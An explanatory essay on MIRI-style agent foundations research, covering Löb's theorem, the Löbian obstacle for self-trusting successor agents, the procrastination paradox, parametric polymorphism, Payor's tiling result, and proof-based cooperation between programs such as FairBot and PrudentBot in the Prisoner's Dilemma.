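# What theoretical alignment research kept and lost in moving from proofs to probabilities

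## The tasks set for a theory of agents, and the logic it began with

Agent foundations is the mathematical study of idealised reasoners and decision-makers, with the aim of understanding advanced AI. It is part of AI alignment, the research that aims to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. Researchers study agents defined exactly as programs, often with unlimited computing time, so that they can prove theorems about them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, did most of this work with a small circle of collaborators. Between about 2013 and 2016, the main tools in the field's models changed from the logic of mathematical proof to probabilities.

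The name "agent foundations" comes from a research agenda that Soares and Fallenstein wrote for MIRI, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014). MIRI added those words to the title only in July 2016, when it was about to start another agenda in parallel and wanted to distinguish the two, according to an update it made that month to *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014).

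Soares and Fallenstein argued for theory by a comparison with chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe reasoned that no mechanism could play the game, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the tree of possible games and backtracks. No computer can build the full tree, but without the idea of it, confidence in a practical shortcut would be hard to justify. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar description of general intelligence before anyone built it. They granted that in many fields application has come before theory, but argued that some of the theory has to come first where mistakes can kill people.

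The computer scientist Marcus Hutter had already defined an ideal of general intelligence, AIXI, in 2000. AIXI considers every computable environment it might be in and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. But AIXI is uncomputable, so none of the environments it considers can contain it. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the field's open problems, compares AIXI to a person playing a video game, because it stands outside the world it acts on. A real machine is part of that world. It is smaller than the world, may meet copies of itself there, and can rewrite its own code. The tasks for a theory of agents come from these facts.

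### Five tasks

MIRI first worked on how an agent could trust its successor. LaVictoire (2015), in *An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research*, gives the example of an AI, Deep Thought 1.0, that acts only when it can show that the consequences will be good. One action open to it is to build Deep Thought 2.0, which is better at deduction. Deep Thought 1.0 cannot work out in advance everything its successor will do, since otherwise the successor would be no smarter. Trust in a successor must therefore not depend on predicting its exact actions, a requirement that Soares and Fallenstein call the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. The trust has to come from something more general, such as knowing that the successor has the same goals and reasons reliably. Researchers say that a property "tiles" when an agent has no wish to change it in its successors or its later self.

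A theory should also cover how an agent cooperates with a program whose code it can read. Reading another mind before dealing with it is far-fetched for people but easy to arrange for software. A good agent would cooperate with programs that cooperate in return, however they are written, and no program could exploit it.

A theory of agents must also account for beliefs about unproved mathematics. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a box with one input chute and two output chutes, containing a complex machine that carries a ball from the input to one of the outputs. Someone may know exactly which machine is in the box and still not know where the ball will come out, because working it out takes too long. Standard probability theory can't represent this uncertainty, because it assumes a reasoner who already knows every logical consequence of every hypothesis. The same problem arises when a reasoner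 forms beliefs about itself, because its own later beliefs are also the output of a computation.

Predicting agents as powerful as oneself is hard for a related reason. If two agents try to predict each other by simulation, each simulation contains another and neither finishes. AIXI fails here too, since it can consider only computable environments, and an environment containing another AIXI is not computable.

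The last task is to judge actions the agent will not take. To choose well, an agent compares what would happen under each option. A deterministic agent in a deterministic world takes exactly one option, and if it knows its own code, it may be able to prove which. Suppose it can prove that it will take action A. Then "I take action B" is false, and in classical logic a false statement implies every statement, so "if I take B, I get a fortune" and "if I take B, I get nothing" are both true. Using probability does not immediately solve the problem, because when B has probability zero, calculating the expected value conditional on taking B involves dividing by zero.

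### Why the first agents acted only on proofs

MIRI's early models dealt with agents that act only after finding a proof that the action meets some standard. Soares and Fallenstein did not expect real AI systems to work this way, and wrote that practical agents must eventually reason about smarter successors under uncertainty. They still started with logic, for two reasons. Engineers who need very high reliability, for example in autopilot software, often use formal verification, and an AI about to rewrite itself might need something similar. Formal logic also has a developed mathematics of self-reference, which all five tasks involve.

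One reader of LaVictoire's notes objected that nothing in AI or cognitive science suggests that agents work by deduction, and that this supposedly easy case seemed to have become impossible. Another asked why a problem must be solvable in pure logic before anyone can solve it in code. LaVictoire replied that it is easier to prove theorems about deterministic objects in formal systems, and that MIRI was "looking first under the streetlight". He expected many of the findings to hold once researchers added randomness and limits on computation.

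There was some evidence for this. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, later proved that the central theorem of the proof-based work has a counterpart for proofs of limited length. Soares and Fallenstein noted that many of the obstacles from logic had also carried over into early probabilistic systems. So the streetlight defence is plausible in general, but researchers still have to check whether each particular result holds outside the logical setting.

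### A theory of arithmetic that covers its own proofs

The logic starts from Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. A proof in PA is a finite list of formulas, each either an axiom or derived from earlier lines by a fixed rule. The usual rule is modus ponens, which leads from "x" and "if x then y" to "y". The notation ⊢ x, written with a turnstile, means that x has a proof in PA.

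PA's sentences are about numbers, but in 1931 Kurt Gödel found a way to make them describe proofs as well. He assigned a code number to every formula and every list of formulas, much as a computer stores a text file as one long binary number. Checking a proof is mechanical, so there is an arithmetical formula that is true of two numbers exactly when the first codes a correct proof of the formula coded by the second. For any sentence x, we can use this formula to build the sentence "some number codes a proof of x", usually abbreviated □x. The box is called the provability operator.

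It is easy to confuse ⊢ x with □x. The first states a fact about PA from outside PA, while the second is a sentence of arithmetic, which PA may or may not be able to prove. PA can also express statements about what any given program outputs, so an agent that looks for proofs in PA can look for proofs about itself or about other agents that do the same.

A theory is sound if everything it proves is true. For a single sentence x, soundness amounts to □x → x: if x has a proof, then x. Most mathematicians take PA to be sound, and so accept every sentence of this form. What PA itself can prove about soundness depends on three properties of the box, the derivability conditions:

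- **Necessitation:** if ⊢ x, then ⊢ □x. Whenever PA proves something, it also proves that a proof exists.
- **Distributivity:** ⊢ □(x → y) → (□x → □y). PA proves that modus ponens preserves provability.
- **Internal necessitation:** ⊢ □x → □□x. PA proves that whatever is provable is provably provable.

The logician Martin Löb put the conditions in this form in 1955, simplifying an older set, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*. Necessitation does not mean that PA proves x → □x, and for many sentences PA does not prove it, since a sentence can be true and still have no proof.

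### Löb's theorem

Löb was answering a question from another logician, Leon Henkin. Gödel had studied a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability, and had shown that PA, if consistent, cannot prove it. Henkin asked about the opposite case, a sentence H for which ⊢ H ↔ □H. Does PA prove H? Löb showed that it does, as a special case of a general theorem:

If ⊢ □x → x, then ⊢ x.

If PA is sound, then □x → x (if PA proves x, then x is true) holds for every sentence x. But PA can prove □x → x only when it can also prove x, which makes the implication trivial.

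The proof also needs the diagonal lemma, which produces sentences that refer to themselves through their code numbers. Programmers use a similar device to write a program that prints its own source code. For any sentence x, the lemma supplies a sentence L that PA proves equivalent to □L → x. Informally, L is the sentence "if I am provable, then x". The argument below is close to the version Priest (2021) wrote for non-logicians in *Inference*.

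| Line | What PA proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □x → x | the assumption of the theorem |
| 2 | L ↔ (□L → x) | diagonal lemma |
| 3 | L → (□L → x) | one direction of line 2 |
| 4 | □(L → (□L → x)) | necessitation, from line 3 |
| 5 | □L → □(□L → x) | distributivity, from line 4 |
| 6 | □L → (□□L → □x) | distributivity again, from line 5 |
| 7 | □L → □□L | internal necessitation |
| 8 | □L → □x | lines 6 and 7 |
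| 9 | □L → x | lines 8 and 1 |
| 10 | L | line 9 and the other direction of line 2 |
| 11 | □L | necessitation, from line 10 |
| 12 | x | lines 9 and 11 |

Lines 2 to 8 hold for any sentence x, true or false, so PA always proves that if L is provable, then x is provable. The proof uses the assumption only in line 9, to get from "x is provable" to "x". The rest follows without any further information about x.

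Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the case of Löb's theorem where x is a contradiction, written ⊥. Denying a statement is the same as claiming that it implies a contradiction, so "PA is consistent", or ¬□⊥, is the same sentence as □⊥ → ⊥, which is line 1 with ⊥ for x. If PA proves this sentence, then by Löb's theorem it also proves ⊥. A consistent PA therefore cannot prove its own consistency. Adding the consistency of PA as a new axiom gives a stronger theory, PA+1, which does prove that PA is consistent. But Löb's theorem applies to PA+1 as well, so PA+1 cannot prove its own consistency, and repeating the step never produces a theory that can.

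Priest points out that this reasoning is close to a paradox. If "true" replaces "provable" in the sentence L, almost the same steps prove any statement. This is Curry's paradox, and the usual response is to restrict the principle that a sentence is true exactly when things are as it describes. Priest is inclined toward a different response. Since □x → x seems true by the meaning of "prove", he thinks we should expect a good system of arithmetic to prove every instance of it. Such systems exist, but they contain contradictions, and modus ponens fails in them. This is a serious drawback for an agent that acts on proofs, because it might find one proof that an action is safe and another that it is not.

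The researchers at MIRI kept classical logic and accepted Löb's theorem. Because of the theorem, an agent that acts on proofs cannot endorse a successor that reasons with the same theory, a problem called the Löbian obstacle. But the theorem also allows two programs that each look for a proof of the other's cooperation to find one.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The standard test for cooperation is a game in which two players each choose once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) and Critch use the same payoffs. In each cell, Player 1's payoff comes first.

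| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player who defects raises their own payoff by 1 and lowers the other player's by 2, whatever the other does. Defection therefore looks like the right choice for both, and they end with 1 each when they could have had 2 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of choices from which neither player could gain by changing alone.

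Now suppose the players are programs that can read each other's source code before they move. Several economists and computer scientists found the same simple solution, a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Two copies of this program get 2 each, and no other program can exploit it. But a stray comment in one copy's code is enough to make both defect, so a theory of agents ought to offer a less fragile solution.

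The game also shows why an agent has a practical need to judge actions it will not take. Suppose an agent plays against an exact copy of itself. If it uses ordinary causal reasoning, it treats the copy's move as fixed, since neither player can physically affect the other, and concludes that it should defect. But the two will always make the same move. Soares and Fallenstein thought the agent should take this into account but could not say exactly how, especially when the other player runs the same algorithm in another programming language, or matches the agent's choice only 98 per cent of the time.

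### The order of events, 2008 to 2016

MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked in *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem* (2008) that Löb's theorem might be an issue for AIs that modify themselves. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), which drew on work at two MIRI workshops in November 2012 and April 2013, modelled agents that approve the construction of agents like themselves. The first attempt at a probabilistic replacement, a paper on the definability of truth in probabilistic logic, also dates from 2013. In January 2014 Barasz and colleagues published their modal agents, programs that choose how to play the Prisoner's Dilemma based on what they can prove about their opponents. Reflective oracles, hypothetical devices that answer questions about programs able to consult the same device, followed in 2015. In September 2016 *Logical Induction*, by Garrabrant,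 Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, presented a computable algorithm that assigns probabilities to all the sentences of a formal language, including sentences about its own probabilities, and refines them over time. Work on proofs and work on probabilities overlapped throughout, and Critch's theorem on proofs of limited length appeared only seven months before logical induction.

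## Trusting a successor by proof

The Vingean principle rules out the most direct way of checking a successor, which is to work out what it will do and see whether the results are good. People already trust some machines without this knowledge. Arbital's encyclopedia-style article *Vingean reflection* gives the example of IBM's chess computer Deep Blue. Its builders could not foresee its moves, but they had good reason to believe the moves would tend towards a win, because they knew how it searched the tree of possible games. In a formal model, the principle allows the agent to reason about every action its successor might take, but not from a forecast that the successor will take one particular action.

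The standard model of a rational agent, the expected utility maximiser, does not fit this restriction because it rates each option by its particular outcomes. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announced a survey of the subject by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, gave this as a reason to study agents that use proofs instead. A proof can cover infinitely many cases without examining them individually. MIRI considered proof the best formal model of abstract reasoning then available.

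### Why a proof-based agent cannot approve its equal

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agent has a goal G and a theory T, such as Peano arithmetic. It takes an action b only if it finds a proof in T of b → G, meaning "if I take action b, the goal is achieved". Suppose that one possible action is to build a successor that follows the same rule with the same theory, but searches for proofs faster. To approve this action, the parent has to prove that building the successor leads to G. Its reasoning would go as follows:

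1. The parent reads the successor's code and proves that the successor acts only on proofs. For every action b′, if the successor takes b′, then □(b′ → G).
2. The parent wants to conclude that whatever the successor does leads to G. For this it needs b′ → G itself, and so far it knows only that b′ → G has a proof.
3. The missing link is □(b′ → G) → (b′ → G), for every action b′ that the successor might take. This is the claim that T is sound about such sentences.
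4. By Löb's theorem, T proves this link for a given b′ only if it already proves b′ → G.

So the parent would need a proof that every action open to the successor leads to the goal. If it had one, the successor would not need to check anything, because any action would do. In any interesting case some of the possible actions are bad, so the parent cannot approve the successor. The human designers believe that T is sound, so they can accept the link in step 3 and conclude that the agent they are building is safe, but the agent cannot repeat their argument about an agent just like itself.

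Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, worked through the obstacle in a more detailed design. Their agent has a default action, such as doing nothing, and a clever component that it does not fully trust. The component suggests other actions, each with a proof that its expected utility is at least as high as the default's. The agent follows a suggestion if the proof checks out and otherwise takes the default action. Each action also determines what code the agent will run next, so even leaving its code unchanged counts as building a successor.

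Here, too, the argument for approving a successor of the same design requires T to prove that its own proofs are sound. By Löb's theorem, T could do so only if it already proved that every action open to the successor is at least as good as the successor's default. The default would then be the worst possible policy, which is undesirable.

The problem also affects an older design, Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself when it can prove that the rewrite is an improvement. Fallenstein and Soares point out a further difficulty with the machine's default, which is to carry on as a Gödel machine unless it can prove that an alternative is better. The machine cannot prove that its own theory is consistent. If the theory were inconsistent, the machine could accept a faulty justification for any policy, including the best one. Because it cannot rule this out, it cannot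 prove that any action is strictly better than carrying on.

### A ladder of theories

A theory cannot prove its own soundness, but it can prove the soundness of a weaker theory. The simplest way around the obstacle, which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff discussed and Fallenstein and Soares took up, uses a series of theories. Let T0 be ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. T1 has all the axioms of T0 and also, for every formula, an axiom that if T0 proves the formula, it is true. T2 adds the same axioms about T1, and so on. Every theory in the series is consistent, assuming ZFC and the existence of a strongly inaccessible cardinal, which is a certain very large infinite set.

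Suppose the first agent uses T5. In step 3, it now needs the principle that what T4 proves is true, which is an axiom of T5. The agent can therefore approve a successor that uses T4.

| Agent | Theory it uses | Strongest theory it can accept in a successor |
|---|---|---|
| First | T5 | T4 |
| Second | T4 | T3 |
| Third | T3 | T2 |
| Fourth | T2 | T1 |
| Fifth | T1 | T0 |
| Sixth | T0 | none on the ladder |

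The first agent can start a line of five more generations. The sixth agent can still act on proofs about the outside world, but this argument gives it no reason to build another agent of the same kind, or even to remain one.

Each generation can also prove less than the one before. The first agent can prove that T4 is consistent, but the second cannot. This is odd for a theory of self-improvement, because a successor may have better hardware and a much faster search and still be unable to prove some theorems that its parent could. The agents cannot avoid this by moving to stronger theories. T6 proves everything that T5 proves, so if T5 could prove that T6 is sound, it could also prove its own soundness, which it cannot do.

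Starting with a stronger theory does not help much. An agent could use a theory above all the numbered ones, with axioms for the soundness of each. It would not have to decide in advance how many generations it will have, but its first successor must use some numbered theory, perhaps the one numbered a million, and each later successor must use a lower-numbered one. Infinite ordinal numbers extend the sequence of theories much further, but the number of generations is still finite, because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

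### The procrastination paradox

The designers believe that T is sound, but adding this belief as an axiom doesn't let the agent trust a successor that reasons in the same theory. The axiom creates a stronger theory, which the agent then reasons in, and the axiom covers only T. It would have to state that the whole new theory is sound, including the axiom itself. The diagonal lemma makes it possible to write down such a theory, but the theory proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it is inconsistent.

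Fallenstein and Soares give an informal version of the argument to show that this is more than a quirk of formal logic. An agent wants a button pressed and does not care when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing, and if it does nothing, it will be in exactly the same situation at the next step, with the same code. It reasons, "Suppose I don't press the button now. At the next step I will either press it, or have found an argument that it will get pressed later anyway. Either way the button gets pressed, so I can leave it for now." The agent does nothing, repeats this reasoning at every later step, and never presses the button.

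The agent in this story needs only enough trust in the reasoning of its later self, not a particular theory of arithmetic. In the formal version, pressing the button has utility 1, waiting has the utility of whatever the agent does next, and the default action is to press. With the self-trust axiom, the agent can prove that waiting is at least as good as pressing.

The paradox shows that an axiom of unlimited self-trust is false as well as unprovable. Peano arithmetic can't prove its own soundness either, but adding that soundness as an axiom does no harm. With unlimited self-trust, the agent proves that the button will get pressed, but it never is. Since the theory has proved something false, it is unsound, and the axiom stating that it is sound is false.

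An agent that uses plain ZFC cannot prove that waiting is safe, so it falls back on its default and presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as "the way that ZFC solves the procrastination paradox". An agent that refuses to rely on its successor at least cannot leave everything to it. Any way around the obstacle has to let the agent delegate, but not forever. Versions of the paradox had already exposed problems in two attempts, one of which used probabilities instead of proofs.

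### Escapes that do not run out

Fallenstein found an infinite sequence of sound theories, T0, T1, T2 and so on, in which each theory trusts the next, so an agent can approve successors indefinitely. Fallenstein and Soares explain that this trust covers only statements of the form "for every number ℓ, such-and-such holds", where a computer could check each single case. An example is "for every ℓ, the AI does not destroy the world up to time ℓ", in a world that a computer could simulate.

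The restriction works because a theory only has to be consistent for its proofs of statements of this form to be trustworthy. If a statement about every ℓ is false, it fails for some ℓ, and a theory that includes basic arithmetic can prove that failure by calculation. Such a theory, if consistent, therefore never proves a false statement of this form. Each theory in Fallenstein's sequence proves that the next is consistent, so the theories still get weaker in this sense, but the sequence has no last theory.

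"The button gets pressed at some time" has a different form. No single calculation can show that it is false, since the button might always be pressed later. Suppose each theory in the sequence also trusted the next for statements like this. Every agent could then leave the button unpressed, reasoning that its successor will either press it or have a proof that someone will. The button would never be pressed, so the theories would have proved something false, contrary to the assumption that they are sound. Limiting what the agents can trust each other about prevents this, and conveniently still lets them promise one another that nothing bad will happen, though not that something good eventually will.

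Fallenstein and Soares show that even with this restriction, an agent can compare two plans by their total utility over an infinite future, provided that it discounts later utility so that the total is finite. The agent then always knows a limit on how much utility the rest of the future can add. This lets it express the comparison as a statement about every finite stretch of time, with that limit added for the remainder, and it can trust its successors about statements of this form.

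Fallenstein's other device, parametric polymorphism, lets parent and successor use the same theory. The theory, written Tκ, contains a symbol κ that stands for an unspecified whole number. For each statement φ(κ), it has an axiom that if κ is greater than 0 and Tκ proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1) is true. An agent using Tκ can therefore trust what the theory proves about κ once κ is replaced by κ − 1.

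We can check from outside Tκ that it is sound whichever number κ stands for. When κ is 0, the special axioms are trivially true, because they apply only when κ is greater than 0. If all the axioms are true when κ is 5, then everything Tκ proves is also true when κ is 5, which makes the special axioms true when κ is 6. The same reasoning works from any number to the next.

Suppose an agent acts only if Tκ proves that nothing bad will happen in the next κ steps. It considers spending one harmless step on building a successor with the same rule. Whatever the successor does, it will have a proof that its action is safe for κ steps. The parent can rely on this proof for κ − 1 steps, which together with the harmless first step gives the κ safe steps it needs. If κ is 0, there are no steps to prove safe. The parent can therefore approve a successor that uses the same theory, and that successor can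 do the same, so the line of successors can continue indefinitely.

The drawback is that the agent does not know how long its guarantee lasts. Tκ is sound even if κ is 0, so it cannot prove that κ is at least 1, let alone 10. So even if the agent proves that nothing bad happens for κ steps, it cannot conclude that the next ten steps are safe. Its designers can, because they know that the theorem holds for every value of κ. The agent's goal must also be divisible into finite stretches of time, which rules out a goal like getting the button pressed eventually.

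Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar later implemented a related idea in a computer proof assistant that uses a logic called HOL. In a paper on "model polymorphism" in HOL, which MIRI lists among its 2015 publications, they got a version of "if this has a proof, it is true" to work inside the program, but they had to assume that certain very large infinite sets exist. This assumption has much the same role as the supply of higher theories on the ladder.

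### Whether the agent needs to prove soundness at all

LessWrong's short reference page *Tiling agents* defines trust in a deterministic logical system as being able to prove that the conclusions of later agents will be true. One objection to the whole line of work is that this definition is too strict, and that the obstacle arises only because of it.

An agent that acts on proofs in T already assumes that T is sound, since otherwise it would have no reason to act on them. The agent does not derive this assumption in T. Soundness depends on how T's sentences relate to the world they describe, and T does not determine that relation. But if the agent relies on its own proofs because it assumes T is sound, it has just as much reason to rely on another agent's proof in T. People use formal reasoning without first proving that it is sound, so perhaps an agent can too.

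The objection is right about one kind of delegation. If a faster machine only searches for proofs and hands them over, its owner can accept them without any theorem about soundness, whatever else the machine believes. Even the original proof-based agent could delegate this way, since it can check each proof as it arrives. The difficulty arises with a successor that will act by itself on proofs nobody has found yet, because the agent has to decide whether to build it before it can check those proofs.

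If the parent does not use the assumption of soundness in that decision, it is the same program as before and still declines. If it does use the assumption, it is in effect reasoning in a stronger theory, T together with "T is sound". It can then approve a successor that reasons in plain T, but not one that makes the same assumption, which leads back to the ladder. If the assumption is meant to cover itself as well, the result is the agent that never presses the button. The objection explains why the designers are entitled to trust the agent, but it does not describe an agent that would behave differently, and the obstacle remains until someone does.

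### Payor's chocolate problem

A more recent proposal, James Payor's *Working through a small tiling result* (2025), does change the agent. It uses a puzzle that a forum user, cousin_it, posed in *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*. Someone either offers a program chocolate or shows it another program's code and asks whether it accepts that program as its successor. The program should take the chocolate and accept a broad range of successors, but every program in every possible chain of successors must take the chocolate too.

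The page with the original puzzle includes a solution that someone named Wei sent by email. Wei's program takes the chocolate, and accepts a successor if Peano arithmetic proves that the successor always takes the chocolate and that it accepts no program that Wei's program would refuse. Wei's program passes this test itself, since it obviously accepts nothing that it refuses. But the range of acceptable successors cannot grow from one generation to the next, so a successor that recognised more safe programs than its parent would fail the test.

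Payor begins with the natural definition. A program is good if it takes the chocolate and accepts only good successors. His first program takes the chocolate and accepts Y whenever □good(Y), that is, whenever the theory T proves that Y is good. To accept a copy of itself, it must prove that it is good, and this comes down to

□good(Y) → good(Y), for every Y.

This is step 3 of the original obstacle. If Y is a program that refuses chocolate, good(Y) is false, and T would have to prove that T never proves good(Y). By Löb's theorem, T can prove this only if T is inconsistent.

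The remedy is a small change in the definition. A program is now good* if it takes the chocolate and if, for every successor Y that it accepts, □good*(Y). Its successors no longer have to be good, only provably good*. The second program takes the chocolate and accepts Y whenever □good*(Y). To accept a copy of itself, it has to prove

□good*(Y) → □good*(Y), for every Y,

which is trivially true. The program accepts its copy, and it also accepts every successor that the first program would have accepted. One reader worried that a definition that refers to itself might have several different solutions, so that programs built on different solutions would distrust each other. The reader then withdrew the point, because by Löb's theorem all the solutions are provably equivalent.

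Payor avoids the part of the obstacle that stops an agent from approving a successor with the same theory, but the agent still cannot trust that theory. It concludes that each of its descendants will come with a proof that it is good*, but never that they will take the chocolate. That further conclusion requires assuming that T is sound, which only an observer outside the system can do. Payor describes the result on his website as a proof-based agent that trusts a copy of itself to make future decisions, which is accurate if "trusts" means "accepts".

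Payor calls the solution brittle and says the idea is at least 13 years old. He gives the example of a program it cannot handle, which accepts successors after finding a proof that a proof of their goodness exists. The extra layer is harmless if T is sound, but the agent cannot remove it, because that would again require T to prove that its own proofs can be trusted. His tentative explanation is that a proof of fixed length cannot show that proofs of every length can be trusted, but can show that some proof will be available each time the agent needs one.

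He also thinks that the change adapts to any standard tiling problem he has seen, but it would go wrong in the procrastination paradox. There, an agent counts as fine if it presses the button, or if it waits and its next self is provably fine. The agent waits whenever it can prove that its next self, which has the same code, is fine. If it finds such a proof, it waits and is fine by definition. If it finds none, it presses the button and is also fine. This argument can be carried out in T, so T proves that the agent is fine, and the agent waits at every step. The method is safe with chocolate because every program in the chain has to take its own chocolate and can't leave that to the next.

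## Cooperating by proof

Löb's theorem stops a proof-based agent from approving an equally powerful agent, but it helps two such agents cooperate. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) considers a Prisoner's Dilemma between programs that read each other's code, and treats the players' choice of programs as a game. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different program while the other player's program stays the same.

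CliqueBot, the program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, forms an equilibrium with its copy because a player who submits anything else gets at most 1 instead of 2. The same approach supports many other outcomes. Suppose the players could reach some pair of average payoffs by choosing their moves independently, perhaps at random. Tennenholtz proved that programs can sustain these payoffs in equilibrium as long as each player gets at least what they could secure if the other tried to punish them, which is 1 here. Such an equilibrium can be unfair. For example, Player 1 might always cooperate while Player 2 cooperates half the time, for average payoffs of 1 and 2.5.

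These equilibria all depend on comparing the text of the programs. J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee both described CliqueBot in the 1980s, Howard as a BASIC program and McAfee as a formula in the theory of computable functions. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014) points out that the two versions would defect against each other. A programmer could give CliqueBot a list of other acceptable programs, but would have to think of every suitable partner in advance.

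### FairBot

FairBot bases its move on what the other program does, however that program is written. It searches for a proof in Peano arithmetic (PA) that its opponent cooperates with it, then cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. This definition refers to FairBot itself, which the diagonal lemma allows. If PA is sound, no program can exploit FairBot, because FairBot cooperates only when PA proves that the opponent cooperates too.

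Two FairBots also cooperate with each other, though this is less obvious. Each needs a proof that the other cooperates, and neither has any instruction to go first, so both searches seem bound to fail. When Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two programs would do, all of them either gave the wrong answer at first or argued invalidly for the right one. Vladimir Slepnev proved that two FairBots cooperate in an unpublished draft of 2012, and Barasz and colleagues give a version of the proof for two FairBots with different code. Let A be the sentence "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2" and B the sentence "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1". The symbol ∧ means "and".

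| Line | What PA proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □B → A | FairBot 1's code |
| 2 | □A → B | FairBot 2's code |
| 3 | (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B) | lines 1 and 2 |
| 4 | □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B) | a proof of "A and B" gives a proof of each |
| 5 | □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B) | lines 3 and 4 |
| 6 | A ∧ B | Löb's theorem, from line 5 |

Since PA proves both A and B, each FairBot finds the proof it is looking for. Line 5 has the form □x → x, the same form as the link that a parent could not prove for every action open to its successor. Here PA needs it for only one sentence and can prove it from the code, because the programmers wrote the code so that a proof of this sentence would make it true.

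The same argument can also produce defection. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) describes a program called CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection"), which defects only if it finds a proof that its opponent defects. Two copies of CUPOD, given enough room to search, find a proof that they both defect, and so they do, even though CUPOD seems more generous than FairBot. In both cases, Löb's theorem leads to the move that requires a proof, which is cooperation for FairBot and defection for CUPOD.

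Two FairBots that search for proofs in different theories can still cooperate if both theories include a common core, such as PA, in which the argument above works. Barasz and colleagues give an extreme example in which one FairBot uses PA+1, which is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, and the other uses PA plus the axiom that PA is inconsistent. The two programs cooperate even though their theories contradict each other.

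### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone, and so gets 2 when it could have had 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues argue against counting this in FairBot's favor, using the example of someone with a cold who is deciding whether to go out. The virus could mutate and put its host in hospital, but it almost certainly won't. This has the structure of a Prisoner's Dilemma with the virus as CooperateBot, yet nobody feels obliged to repay the virus by infecting their friends. If the person did care about the virus's welfare, the payoffs would be different and the game would no longer be a Prisoner's Dilemma.

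They therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if both of these conditions hold:

- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects.

CooperateBot fails the DefectBot test. The test uses a stronger theory because it requires a proof of defection, and a program like FairBot defects when it fails to find a proof that its opponent cooperates. PA proves that DefectBot defects, but to show that FairBot defects against it, we must also show that PA does not prove that DefectBot cooperates. PA could prove both that DefectBot defects and that it cooperates only if PA were inconsistent. The argument therefore needs the consistency of PA, which PA+1 has as an axiom and PA cannot prove.

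Proving that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot also requires PA+1. If PrudentBot used plain PA for both searches, it would defect against FairBot and even against its own copy. With PA+1 for the DefectBot search, both FairBot and PrudentBot pass that test, and PA can prove that they pass. The only remaining condition is the one PrudentBot shares with FairBot, and the programs cooperate by the argument in the table above.

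These are the results when the four programs play each other, with the payoff of the program on the left first:

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **DefectBot** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **FairBot** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **PrudentBot** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

No program could do better than PrudentBot against any of these four opponents. A program could get more than 2 from FairBot or PrudentBot only by exploiting them, which is impossible if PA is sound.

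### How provability logic decides a match

Predicting what two arbitrary programs will do to each other is difficult, and sometimes impossible. Barasz and colleagues avoided the problem by studying a restricted class, the modal agents. A modal agent's move depends only on what is provable about its opponent's moves, either against the agent itself or against simpler modal agents. We can write its rule as a formula in which every mention of the opponent's moves is inside a box:

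- FairBot cooperates with X ↔ □(X cooperates with FairBot).
- PrudentBot cooperates with X ↔ □(X cooperates with PrudentBot) ∧ □(¬□⊥ → X defects against DefectBot).

Here ¬□⊥ is the sentence "PA is consistent", so PrudentBot's last box amounts to a proof in PA+1.

When two modal agents meet, their rules form a set of equations. A theorem of provability logic guarantees that such equations have exactly one solution, up to provable equivalence. Kripke semantics provides a way to find it, which here means working out the moves at a series of levels, numbered from 0. At each level, □x counts as true if x is true at all lower levels. Level 0 has no levels below it, so every □x is true there. The moves eventually stop changing from one level to the next, and these final moves are the ones the agents actually make.

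| Level | FairBot against FairBot | FairBot against DefectBot | PrudentBot against CooperateBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates |
| 1 | cooperates | defects | cooperates |
| 2 | cooperates | defects | defects |
| 3 and above | cooperates | defects | defects |

FairBot cooperates with DefectBot at level 0 only because every box is true there. DefectBot defects at level 0, so the box is false at level 1, and FairBot defects from there up. The levels also show how strong a theory is needed to prove each result. PA proves whatever holds at every level, PA+1 whatever holds from level 1 up, and PA+2 whatever holds from level 2 up. So PA proves that two FairBots cooperate, but proving that PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot requires PA+2.

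Two of the researchers wrote a computer program that does these calculations efficiently, although the agents themselves would have to search through infinitely many proofs.

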